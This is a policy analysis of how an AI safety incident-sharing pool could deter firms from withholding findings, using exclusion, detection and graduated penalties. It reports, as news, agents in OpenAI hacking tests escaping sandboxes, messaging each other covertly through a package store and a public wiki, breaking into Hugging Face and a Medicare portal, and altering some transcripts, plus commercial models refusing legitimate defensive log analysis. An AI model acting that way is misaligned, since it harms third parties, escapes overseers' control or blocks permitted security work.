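Britain and the United States signed a new agreement in July 1958. According to its preamble, as compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, both had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain's own programme had given the Americans a reason to resume cooperation, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener to work with allies. The model above misses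 this effect. An excluded firm that builds good tests of its own may become a member the pool wants back, and it can then bargain over the terms.

New Zealand, a much smaller country, reacted differently. In 1984 its prime minister, David Lange, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. The United States reduced intelligence sharing after a 1985 dispute over a ship visit, and New Zealand has been partly suspended from the ANZUS defence treaty since 1986. Its parliament nevertheless wrote the ban into law in 1987, and the ban is still in force.

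New Zealand could not have replaced American intelligence on its own, but it still had other partners. It remained in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, Britain and Canada. In 1987 Lange authorised a new listening station at Waihopai. It began operating two years later, and New Zealand shared the intelligence collected there with its allies.

Some New Zealand officials may even have welcomed part of the penalty. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2004, people who held senior posts at the time of the ban said that one argument for it was that it would take the country out of ANZUS, and that the reasons for wanting to leave were partly economic. A firm that finds it expensive or legally risky to belong to a safety pool might also be content to leave.

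Neither country had lost access for failing to share. Britain had contributed a great deal to the wartime project, and Congress passed the 1946 Act to control nuclear technology. The American dispute with New Zealand was over ship visits. The two cases therefore help show how an excluded party reacts, but not whether the threat of exclusion makes anyone share. Governments will also spend more on independence than most companies would.

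### An open model in an emergency

Hugging Face had much less time to find a substitute. When its staff began to investigate the July break-in, they wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading commercial models. The work meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers blocked the requests because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

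The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. They used it to work out the order of events, identify the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the log never went to an outside provider.

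Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) gives more detail. The security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The intruder had encrypted much of its attack code, and Hugging Face's team used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it.

The effect on Hugging Face's investigators was much like being suddenly excluded from a tool, and they found a good replacement almost immediately. However, Anthropic was not penalising Hugging Face, and Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safety filters.

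They could do so because Z.ai had already paid to train the model. Hugging Face needed only the computers to run it and people who knew how. In the example above, if the substitute cost 1 instead of 10, the loss from the first exclusion would fall from 27.6 to 18.6. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, is a practical guide to doing this. A company that follows it pays for the substitute and gets through the delay before it needs the model.

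Not every company could react as quickly as Hugging Face, which has the necessary hardware and staff. A hospital that uses a chatbot probably doesn't have them. GLM-5.2 also replaced only a tool for analysing the log. Hugging Face could not use it to find out that the attack had come from an OpenAI test.

Z.ai had also needed a substitute. The United States has put the company on a trade blacklist, and James (2026) reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that GLM-5.2 relies on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The restrictions on Z.ai thus helped produce a model that other companies can use when they lose access to American models.

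### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a pool's main benefit were access to its members' best models, the time open models take to catch up with closed ones would give a rough idea of how long exclusion would hurt. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's own service.

Several groups have estimated this lead by asking how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability, as did earlier estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For hacking ability, there are estimates by Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

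| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | How far behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | General | 177 days |

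On these figures, an excluded firm would wait three to seven months for an open model as good as the closed one it had lost. That is one to two periods, or slightly more, in the model above. By then the closed models have usually improved again, so a firm that depends on open ones stays a few months behind for as long as it is excluded. This lag matters most when attackers are using the newest models.

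An average can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In another US government evaluation, NIST tested whether models could turn known software flaws into attacks that take full control of a target. The open model Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. A firm that needed a model to find out whether such an attack was possible could not have used Kimi K3 as a substitute for the strongest models.

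Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A pool that gave its members access to such models would therefore be harder to replace than his figures suggest.

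Open models have two advantages as a substitute. The first is that they are cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. The second is that nobody can withdraw a model once a firm has downloaded it, so the firm's outside option can't fall below what that copy can do, however good the pool's tools become.

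The next open model might not be so easy to get. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The wait was short, since Epoch AI was describing it as an open-weight model by October, but a firm that relied on open models would have had no say in Z.ai's decision to release it.

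These estimates also cover only one kind of tool. A good open model can help a firm write tests or search its logs, but it won't contain the confidential incident reports that SAFE would collect. A copy of the Frontier Model Forum's dataset of dangerous biology prompts may also not appear within a few months of the original.

### Rival pools

A rival pool is the only substitute that can supply reports of other firms' incidents, so it threatens the original pool more directly than any tool does. Whether an excluded firm can start one depends largely on how much it can offer other firms.

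In the earlier example, one large developer makes ten useful findings a quarter and five smaller firms make two each. If the pool excludes the large developer, each smaller firm gets eight findings from the other four. The large developer can then offer any of them a private exchange. A firm that leaves the pool to accept gets ten findings instead of eight, even if no other firm follows. The developer has good reason to make the same offer to all five, and if they all accept, it gets back all the findings it lost when it was excluded.

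A small firm has no such power. If the pool excludes one of the five, each of the other small firms still gets 16 findings, and the excluded firm can offer only two.

If the smaller firms can belong to both pools, each can stay in the original pool and also trade with the large developer. Exclusion then has little effect, unless the rule against shielding offenders also covers members' own findings. Members might resist that, because a member that obeyed the rule would give up ten findings a quarter to punish another firm.

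An excluded developer would not have to build a network of contacts from scratch. AI companies can already choose between the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, and they may soon have a third option in the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. None of these groups was set up to help excluded firms, though, and the standards body may never pool findings.

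Having several pools can also leave every firm with less information. If the firms in the example split into two groups that share nothing with each other, each firm loses the other group's findings, and a campaign that targets both groups becomes harder to detect. A pool that excludes a large developer may therefore lose some of its remaining members' findings as well as that developer's.

### Are the largest laboratories the hardest to deter?

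Exclusion would probably hurt the largest AI laboratories least. They see more attacks and more failures of their own agents than anyone else, and they don't need a pool to give them a capable model. They can also more easily justify the cost of a substitute.

Suppose the substitute in the first example costs 40 instead of 10. It would reduce the firm's loss from exclusion by only 36.5, so the firm doesn't build it and loses the full 54. For a firm five times as large, suppose the pool and any substitute are worth five times as much. The substitute would then reduce its loss by about 182, so it builds one, and its total loss falls from 270 to about 128, including the 40 it spends. If lawsuits and bad publicity also make its findings five times as costly to share, that loss deters it no more than a loss of about 26 would deter the smaller firm.

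However, a large laboratory also has more at stake. A jailbreak that works on a model with hundreds of millions of users can do more damage than the same jailbreak on a model with a few thousand, so a timely warning is worth more to the larger company. The example accounts for this by making access worth five times as much to the larger firm. But it also assumes that money can buy a substitute nearly as good as the pool, which is doubtful for information about other firms' incidents, however large the budget. If a substitute raised the outside option only from 4 to 5 for the smaller firm, and in proportion for the larger one, it would save the larger firm about 36, less than the 40 it would cost to build. The larger firm would then have no reason to build it, and exclusion would hurt both firms equally relative to their size.

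The largest AI laboratories, like the large lenders that joined PayNet early, may be especially good at using what others share. They have the staff to test a rival's finding on their own models within a day, while a small deployer might not know how to use it.

Recent events also give some reason to doubt that a large laboratory can rely on its own monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI apparently learned what its models had done only from Hugging Face's announcement in July.

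This is weaker evidence for the value of a pool than it first appears. OpenAI already had the warning signs in May and did not act on them, so it might have ignored a competitor's warning too. Hugging Face published its disclosure in July, so OpenAI would have seen it even if every pool had excluded the company.

Whether exclusion can deter a large developer probably depends most on who else is in the pool. If two more developers as large as the one in the example joined, an excluded large developer would miss 30 findings a quarter instead of ten, and an excluded small firm would miss 38 instead of 18, so the gap between them would be much smaller in proportion. Other large developers' findings are also the hardest to replace, because few other companies run models as capable or at such scale.

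The Frontier Model Forum includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it could threaten to cut any one of them off from what the other two share. If only one of the three joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, the alliance would have much less to withhold from that firm.

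## How would a pool know that a firm had withheld a finding?

The Frontier Model Forum could cut off OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for withholding a finding only if the other members found out. A pool's members see only the reports that firms send, so when a firm sends nothing, they can't tell whether it is hiding a finding or has none to report.

If a firm that should have many findings reports none, that is some evidence that it is withholding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large developer makes at least one finding worth sharing in 80% of quarters, and that each quarter is independent of the others. If it is honest, it will report nothing for three quarters in a row less than 1% of the time. An honest small deployer that makes such a finding in only 20% of quarters will report nothing for that long about half the time, so a pool that excluded silent firms would lose many honest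 small ones. The large developer could also easily avoid suspicion by reporting nine findings and withholding a tenth.

Firms can also honestly disagree about what they should have reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. One company may call an event a near miss while another calls it a failed test, so a pool needs a written definition before it can accuse anyone of withholding.

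All of this affects p, the detection probability in the sharing condition. The firm in the earlier table that accepted a sharing cost of up to 2.8 when p was 0.1 would accept only up to 0.5 if p were 0.01. An incident that damages another company may well have a p above 0.1, while a near miss that only a few employees know about could have a p below 0.01.

### What victims can see

Victims often have good reason to speak up. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity connected with a hacking test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on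 another company's service.

Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. This comparison suggested that OpenAI's models were involved, and the company disclosed their role the next day. A pool could make such comparisons routine, for example by letting members check stolen credentials against one another's records.

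Hugging Face could not see the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they were meant to use only for downloads. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

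If SAFE's four-business-day deadline had applied to the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July, a report would have been due by about 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Other developers could then have checked their own package stores, though the report might not have protected Hugging Face.

It's less clear whether OpenAI was withholding anything at that point. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Different teams can each know part of a finding without anyone putting the parts together, and from outside this looks the same as concealment.

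The victim of a breach may not notice it, as happened when an internal OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

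On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

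OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. It apparently spent up to 54 of those days unaware of what its agent had done, and at least 29 knowing but not telling the victim. A pool would want to treat those two periods very differently, but only OpenAI's internal records could show when the company found out.

### Why California did not require a report

A reporting law could create an official record for a pool to compare with what a firm has shared. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

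*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law might not have required a firm to report a finding. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

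The attack arguably met some of these conditions. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability and did not expect an attack on a real company. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve their tasks, and it was even harder to show a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge such questions until they have the information a report would provide.

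California's legislature had narrowed SB 53 before passing it. A State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law.

The state also has trouble detecting violations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

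### Outside researchers and government evaluators

Outside researchers can find incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has disclosed, if the agents left traces in public. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, according to Reuters. The agents had used the wiki as a message board.

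A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts on 2 June but removed them as spam, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator had not recognised the posts as the work of rogue agents, and so had no reason to warn anyone.

OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks when Reuters published the story in early September, according to Reuters reporting quoted in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026). OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and did not belong in its report on that attack, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other researchers then found at least 12 more websites where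 agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions.

This is the clearest case of 2026 in which outsiders uncovered something that a developer reportedly knew and had not disclosed. The researchers could uncover it only because the agents wrote on a public website. They could not have found messages that the agents left in OpenAI's internal package store.

Government evaluators, by contrast, test the models themselves. If they found that a released model could help someone make a weapon, and its developer hadn't told the pool, the other members would have reason to question the developer. But the evaluators might have found this only because they tested the model more thoroughly than the developer had. They can also miss anything a firm does with models it doesn't give them. An unreleased research model was behind much of the attack on Hugging Face.

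### Auditors, employees and logs

An auditor can look inside the firm, within limits that the firm usually helps to set. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

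Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators said they had disclosed any other important removals. Such an audit can establish in detail what the agents did. To prove withholding, a pool would also need to know what the company's staff had understood and when, which was outside this investigation's scope.

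METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access. According to The Decoder, it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A pool could require its members to accept such investigations, but it would have to rely on their agreement, whereas a government can compel answers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October for more details about the security of its models.

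Employees are the most likely source for a finding that left no trace outside the company, and they may also know whether managers decided to keep it quiet. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law extends whistleblower protections, but the Assembly's analysis shows that the legislature removed contractors from them. Protections for reporting to the authorities may also not cover reporting to a pool of the company's competitors.

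Stored logs can reveal even those failures, sometimes months later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, which it could not have done if it had deleted the records. Logs can also show when staff first looked at an incident. But the firm usually controls the logs, and they are imperfect evidence, since agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

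### GovAI's diagnosis

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required incident reporting, so GovAI concludes that these requirements have important gaps, both for uncovering incidents and for learning from them.

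GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, the activity inside OpenAI in May and June might have been reportable before anyone outside suffered serious harm. A duty to report makes it easier to penalise a firm once a near miss becomes known, because the firm can't say it wasn't obliged to mention it, but the duty doesn't uncover the near miss by itself.

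The brief also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, and for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. Preserving data gives others more time to discover a withheld finding. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a lawsuit, a similar incident elsewhere, or some other event leads someone to search a firm's old logs. If the firm deletes its logs after one quarter, the chance of discovery is 10%. If it must keep them for two years, the chance rises to 57%.

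GovAI addresses its recommendations to policymakers, but a pool could write the same requirements into its membership contract. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These could give a pool the evidence it needs without its members having to investigate a competitor.

### The incentive not to look

Because a firm can't withhold a finding it never made, some firms may choose to investigate less if a pool punishes withholding.

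Suppose that searching a quarter's logs costs a firm 1 and has a 50% chance of revealing a serious problem. Finding and fixing the problem is worth 3 to the firm, so the search brings in 1.5 on average and the firm does it. Now suppose that the firm belongs to a pool whose threat of exclusion is strong enough to make it share whatever it finds, and that sharing a finding costs it 2. The average cost of searching rises to 2, which is 0.5 more than the search brings in, so the firm stops searching. The pool gets no report, and any problem stays unfixed.

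Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect in reporting laws. If a law requires a company to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, but sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do a less rigorous one or skip it.

The events of 2026 don't show that any firm withheld a finding. OpenAI called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the wiki incident "false", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. OpenAI's review of past runs also suggests that it wasn't withholding findings, because the review revealed the Medicare breach when the victim had apparently noticed nothing. But OpenAI did the review after a public scandal, when it had unusually strong reasons to find out what else its agents had done.

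A pool can weaken this incentive by requiring firms to look for problems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share the results of their safety evaluations, incidents and near misses. A firm would then have to report even when a test found nothing. If every member had to run the same tests, a firm would gain nothing by skipping them. A signed statement that a firm has found no problems is also more useful to a pool than silence, because someone may later prove it false.

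### Trivial and late contributions

Kolt and colleagues also propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. Taken literally, though, this rule would let a firm qualify with one trivial report.

A firm can keep its access while contributing little. It can use a language model to reword a known jailbreak 500 times and submit each version separately. It can leave out the details that other firms would need to reproduce a problem. Or it can report a flaw only after fixing it everywhere and launching its next product, by which time attackers may have used the same flaw against its competitors.

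One response to such padding is to award points for new material and context, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. An AI pool could give credit in several ways, and a firm could try to game each of them.

| What earns credit | What it discourages | How a firm could still game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of reports | Complete silence | Submit many trivial reports |
| Novelty | Copies of known findings | Split one finding into several, or make small changes to old ones |
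| Speed | Old findings | Misstate when it made the discovery |
| Usefulness to other members | Trivial or vague reports | Trade favourable ratings with another member |

Usefulness is the hardest of these to fake if the pool measures it by results. For example, a report could earn one point for every other member that reproduces the problem on its own models. A firm that submitted 500 rewordings of a jailbreak that everyone had already blocked would then earn no points.

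This would work less well for near misses. Other firms can't easily reproduce a strange event in one company's test environment, and its importance may become clear only after something similar happens elsewhere. Competitors may also give a valuable report a low score so that its sender earns fewer points. A pool could have its own analysts score the reports, but it would have to pay them and trust them with every member's secrets.

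Crediting only new findings has a drawback too, because it would discourage firms from sending duplicate reports. If three firms independently report the same jailbreak, the second and third reports show that attackers are probably using it widely.

### What happened in file-sharing networks

People who share files online have tested contribution rules on a much larger scale. BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, divides each file into pieces that users download from one another. Its software normally sends pieces to the users who are sending the most in return. It also sends some pieces to randomly chosen users, because newcomers have nothing to trade yet.

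*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moor and colleagues, 2006) describes BitThief, a program that never uploaded any real data. It connected to as many users as it could and collected the free pieces from each. This let it download entire files, even when no user with the complete file was sharing it. A safety pool that lets new members read everything during a trial period could have the same problem if a firm can keep rejoining through different subsidiaries.

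Another program, BitTyrant, did contribute, but only where doing so improved its own downloads. It gave each partner just enough to keep that partner sending, and used the rest of its capacity to attract others. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues found in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007) that this made downloads a median of 70% faster for a user with a one-megabit connection. They also showed that average performance could fall if everyone behaved this way. The rules had given BitTorrent users no reason to share much of what they shared. The same may be true of AI firms that now share voluntarily, and a precise minimum could encourage them to work out how little they can share without being excluded.

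Some private BitTorrent sites have a stricter rule. They record each user's uploads and downloads, and cut off those whose ratio of uploads to downloads falls too low. *Public and private BitTorrent communities* (Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, 2010) studied more than half a million users across five public and private communities. Downloads were much faster in the private ones, which also had more users offering complete files for each user still downloading. The ratio rule probably explains part of this difference, but private sites also choose their members and manage their content more carefully.

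The rule burdens honest users. In *Fast download but eternal seeding*, Jia, Rahman and colleagues (2011) used a mathematical model and simulations to study communities where more people offer files than want them. Users had to stay online for a very long time to earn enough credit, often while uploading very little, and those with slow connections had to stay longest. Small firms could have similar trouble in a safety pool that rewards novelty, because large developers with more staff would often report the same flaws first.

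Users can also fake their ratios. Sites commonly calculate the ratio from totals that each user's own software reports, and a modified program can report uploads that never took place. A site can catch some of this by comparing totals, since every real upload is somebody else's download. But the ratio doesn't show which files a user has chosen not to offer. Someone who owns a rare recording can keep it private and maintain an excellent ratio by uploading popular films.

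## Can access be cut without making the public less safe?

Cutting an AI firm off from a safety pool may harm people who had no part in the firm's decisions, whereas a private BitTorrent site that cuts off a user for uploading too little harms only that user. Suppose criminals find a jailbreak that gets AI customer-service agents to hand over account details. The pool's members receive a warning and block the jailbreak the same day. An excluded firm that sells such agents to banks doesn't get the warning, and the criminals spend the next two weeks robbing the banks' customers.

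The main objection to exclusion is that it could make the public less safe. In 2016, critics of VirusTotal's rule similarly warned that cutting off security firms would expose those firms' customers. An AI firm's failures can also affect people who never chose to deal with it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that Hugging Face knew nothing about.

The pool value v includes only what the firm gains from access. If a missed warning leads to thefts, the firm may pay for some of the damage through lawsuits and lost sales, but other people bear the rest. The public can therefore lose more from an exclusion than the excluded firm does.

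### Weighing the harm

A contribution rule makes the public safer if the extra sharing averts more harm than the exclusions add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool has 20 firms and eight share their findings. A new rule raises that number to 14. The pool excludes two of the other six, and the remaining four keep withholding undetected. If each new sharer averts 3 units of harm a quarter and each exclusion adds 5, the rule averts 18 units and adds 10, so harm falls by 8 units a quarter.

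Now suppose the two excluded firms have hundreds of millions of users each, and each exclusion adds 50 units of harm. The rule then adds 100 units and still averts only 18. Even if all ten of the other withholding firms began to share, they would avert only 30.

Nobody can yet fill in these numbers for a real AI pool, but the result in the example depends heavily on the size of the excluded firms.

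The result also depends on how long the exclusion lasts. If the pool readmits the two large firms after one quarter, their exclusion adds the 100 units only once, while the six new sharers avert 18 every quarter. After six quarters they will have averted 108, more than the exclusion added, provided that they keep sharing and the pool doesn't have to exclude any firm that large again. Permanent exclusion would add 100 units every quarter, so the 18 averted would never offset it.

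Large firms may also have good substitutes for the pool. Excluding them would then add much less than 50 units, but the threat would not deter them much either. A firm that depends heavily on the pool is easier to deter, but its users are in more danger if deterrence fails. To avoid this trade-off, a pool has to withdraw benefits that matter more to the firm than to its users.

### Choosing what to withhold

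The benefits of a pool differ a good deal in this respect.

| Benefit | Could the pool withdraw it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent warnings | No | Users and third parties would suffer most of the harm |
| Early notice | Yes, for problems that attackers are unlikely to exploit soon | The firm has less time to prepare a fix, but still gets a warning if the danger grows |
| Detailed data, such as full incident records | Yes | The firm has to do more of its own analysis, and any harm builds up slowly |
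| Tools | Some of them | A hosted test may mainly save staff time, while a filter protects users directly |
| A vote on the pool's rules | Yes | The firm loses influence, and its users lose almost nothing |

A pool that kept sending urgent warnings to everyone, including excluded firms, would weaken the threat of exclusion. Suppose access is worth 10 to a firm, and 3 of that comes from urgent warnings it can't get elsewhere. In the first row of the earlier table, the firm's outside option was 4. If it still received the warnings after exclusion, its outside option would rise to 7, and the highest sharing cost it would accept would fall from 4.9 to 2.5.

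The public may still be better off. Suppose the weaker threat persuades only four of the 20 firms to start sharing, instead of six, but each exclusion adds 1 unit of harm instead of 5. The rule then averts 12 units of harm and adds 2, for a net gain of 10 instead of 8. If the excluded firms are very large and the harm from each exclusion falls from 50 units to 10, the rule averts 12 units and adds 20, so the public still loses, though far less than before.

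It isn't always obvious which warnings are urgent, but a pool should probably treat a finding as urgent if attackers are already using it or could easily start. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a product announcement from November 2026, attackers can turn a software flaw into a working attack in a matter of hours. In the company's data, 38% of critical exposures from its monthly security updates remained unpatched for more than five days. Microsoft was promoting a product for this gap, but if the figures are roughly right, even a few days' delay can be dangerous. A jailbreak may need no preparation, because anyone who has the text can paste it into a chatbot.

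The warnings must also contain enough detail to act on. Unangst, in *regarding embargoes*, describes how, in 2016, people published hints and partial workarounds for a flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, without explaining the flaw. Defenders thought they were safe and had no way to check, while attackers could work out the flaw from the hints. An AI pool that told excluded firms only that "a new jailbreak is circulating" would repeat this mistake. The pool would have to send them the jailbreak and withhold things like the members' analysis of where it came from.

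There is also a case against withholding tools. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations thought would most improve AI security. An open collection of trusted security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about incidents came second for importance. If these experts are right, a pool that restricted basic tools to get more reports would give up one of the most cost-effective ways to make AI safer. The Frontier Model Forum, which plans to distribute tools through its exchange, could withhold those that mainly reduce its members' work and leave the basic safeguards open.

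### Starting with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations usually had graduated sanctions. These penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. In Japanese villages with common land, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules might demand a little cash and some saké. Villages reserved ostracism for much more serious cases.

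Ostrom argued that a small penalty is often enough to remind someone of the rules, and that it reassures everyone else that offenders get caught. A heavy fine for a first offence, perhaps committed in a bad year, may only make the offender resentful and less willing to comply.

An AI pool could follow the same pattern:

1. After a first lapse, the pool privately tells the firm what it failed to report and sets a deadline.
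2. If the firm misses the deadline, it loses its vote.
3. If it withholds another finding, it loses early notice, detailed data and the hosted tools for a fixed time.
4. If it continues, it keeps only the urgent warnings until it has reported what it withheld.

This would suit a pool in which many lapses are honest mistakes. A firm whose lawyers took too long to approve a report would lose nothing that protects its users. The pool could also stop at the second or third step for a very large firm, if going further would endanger too many people.

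But AI firms can't see one another's findings the way Ostrom's villagers could often see one another's animals and ditches. If a pool detects one withheld finding in ten, a firm that reaches the last step only after being caught three times can expect to have withheld about 30 findings by then. The groups that had to give strikes in Levy's experiment had a milder version of this problem. A pool therefore needs few steps, and the power to skip some when a firm has deliberately hidden something serious.

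The pool would also have to decide whether to announce a penalty. A public notice would let customers switch suppliers or take precautions, and the threat of bad publicity might deter a firm more than the threat of losing data. But attackers would also learn which company was no longer getting the pool's full help. Announcing that a firm had lost its vote would carry much less of this risk.

### Microsoft's early notices

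Microsoft has run a system of graded access for years. On one Tuesday a month, it releases fixes for flaws in its software. Attackers study the fixes to learn what the flaws were, then target computers that haven't been updated. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP, tells security companies about the flaws in advance so that their products can block attacks by the time the fixes come out.

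Microsoft now divides these companies into four tiers. The lowest tier gets general information six hours before the release, and the next gets guidance 24 hours before it. Experienced companies that share threat data and protect their customers effectively can get five days' notice. A small, invitation-only group helps test the guidance. Moving a company from five days' notice to six hours takes away 114 hours of preparation each month, but its customers can still install the fix when everyone else does.

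Members must also report twice in each cycle. Ten days after the release they send feedback on the information they received, and after 30 days they list the flaws they built protections for, with data on how those protections performed. A company that falls below the programme's minimum requirements faces suspension and possibly expulsion, so under the written rules a member that doesn't report can lose its access. But these reports mostly cover what a company did with Microsoft's information, and the listed requirements don't include reporting failures in its own products.

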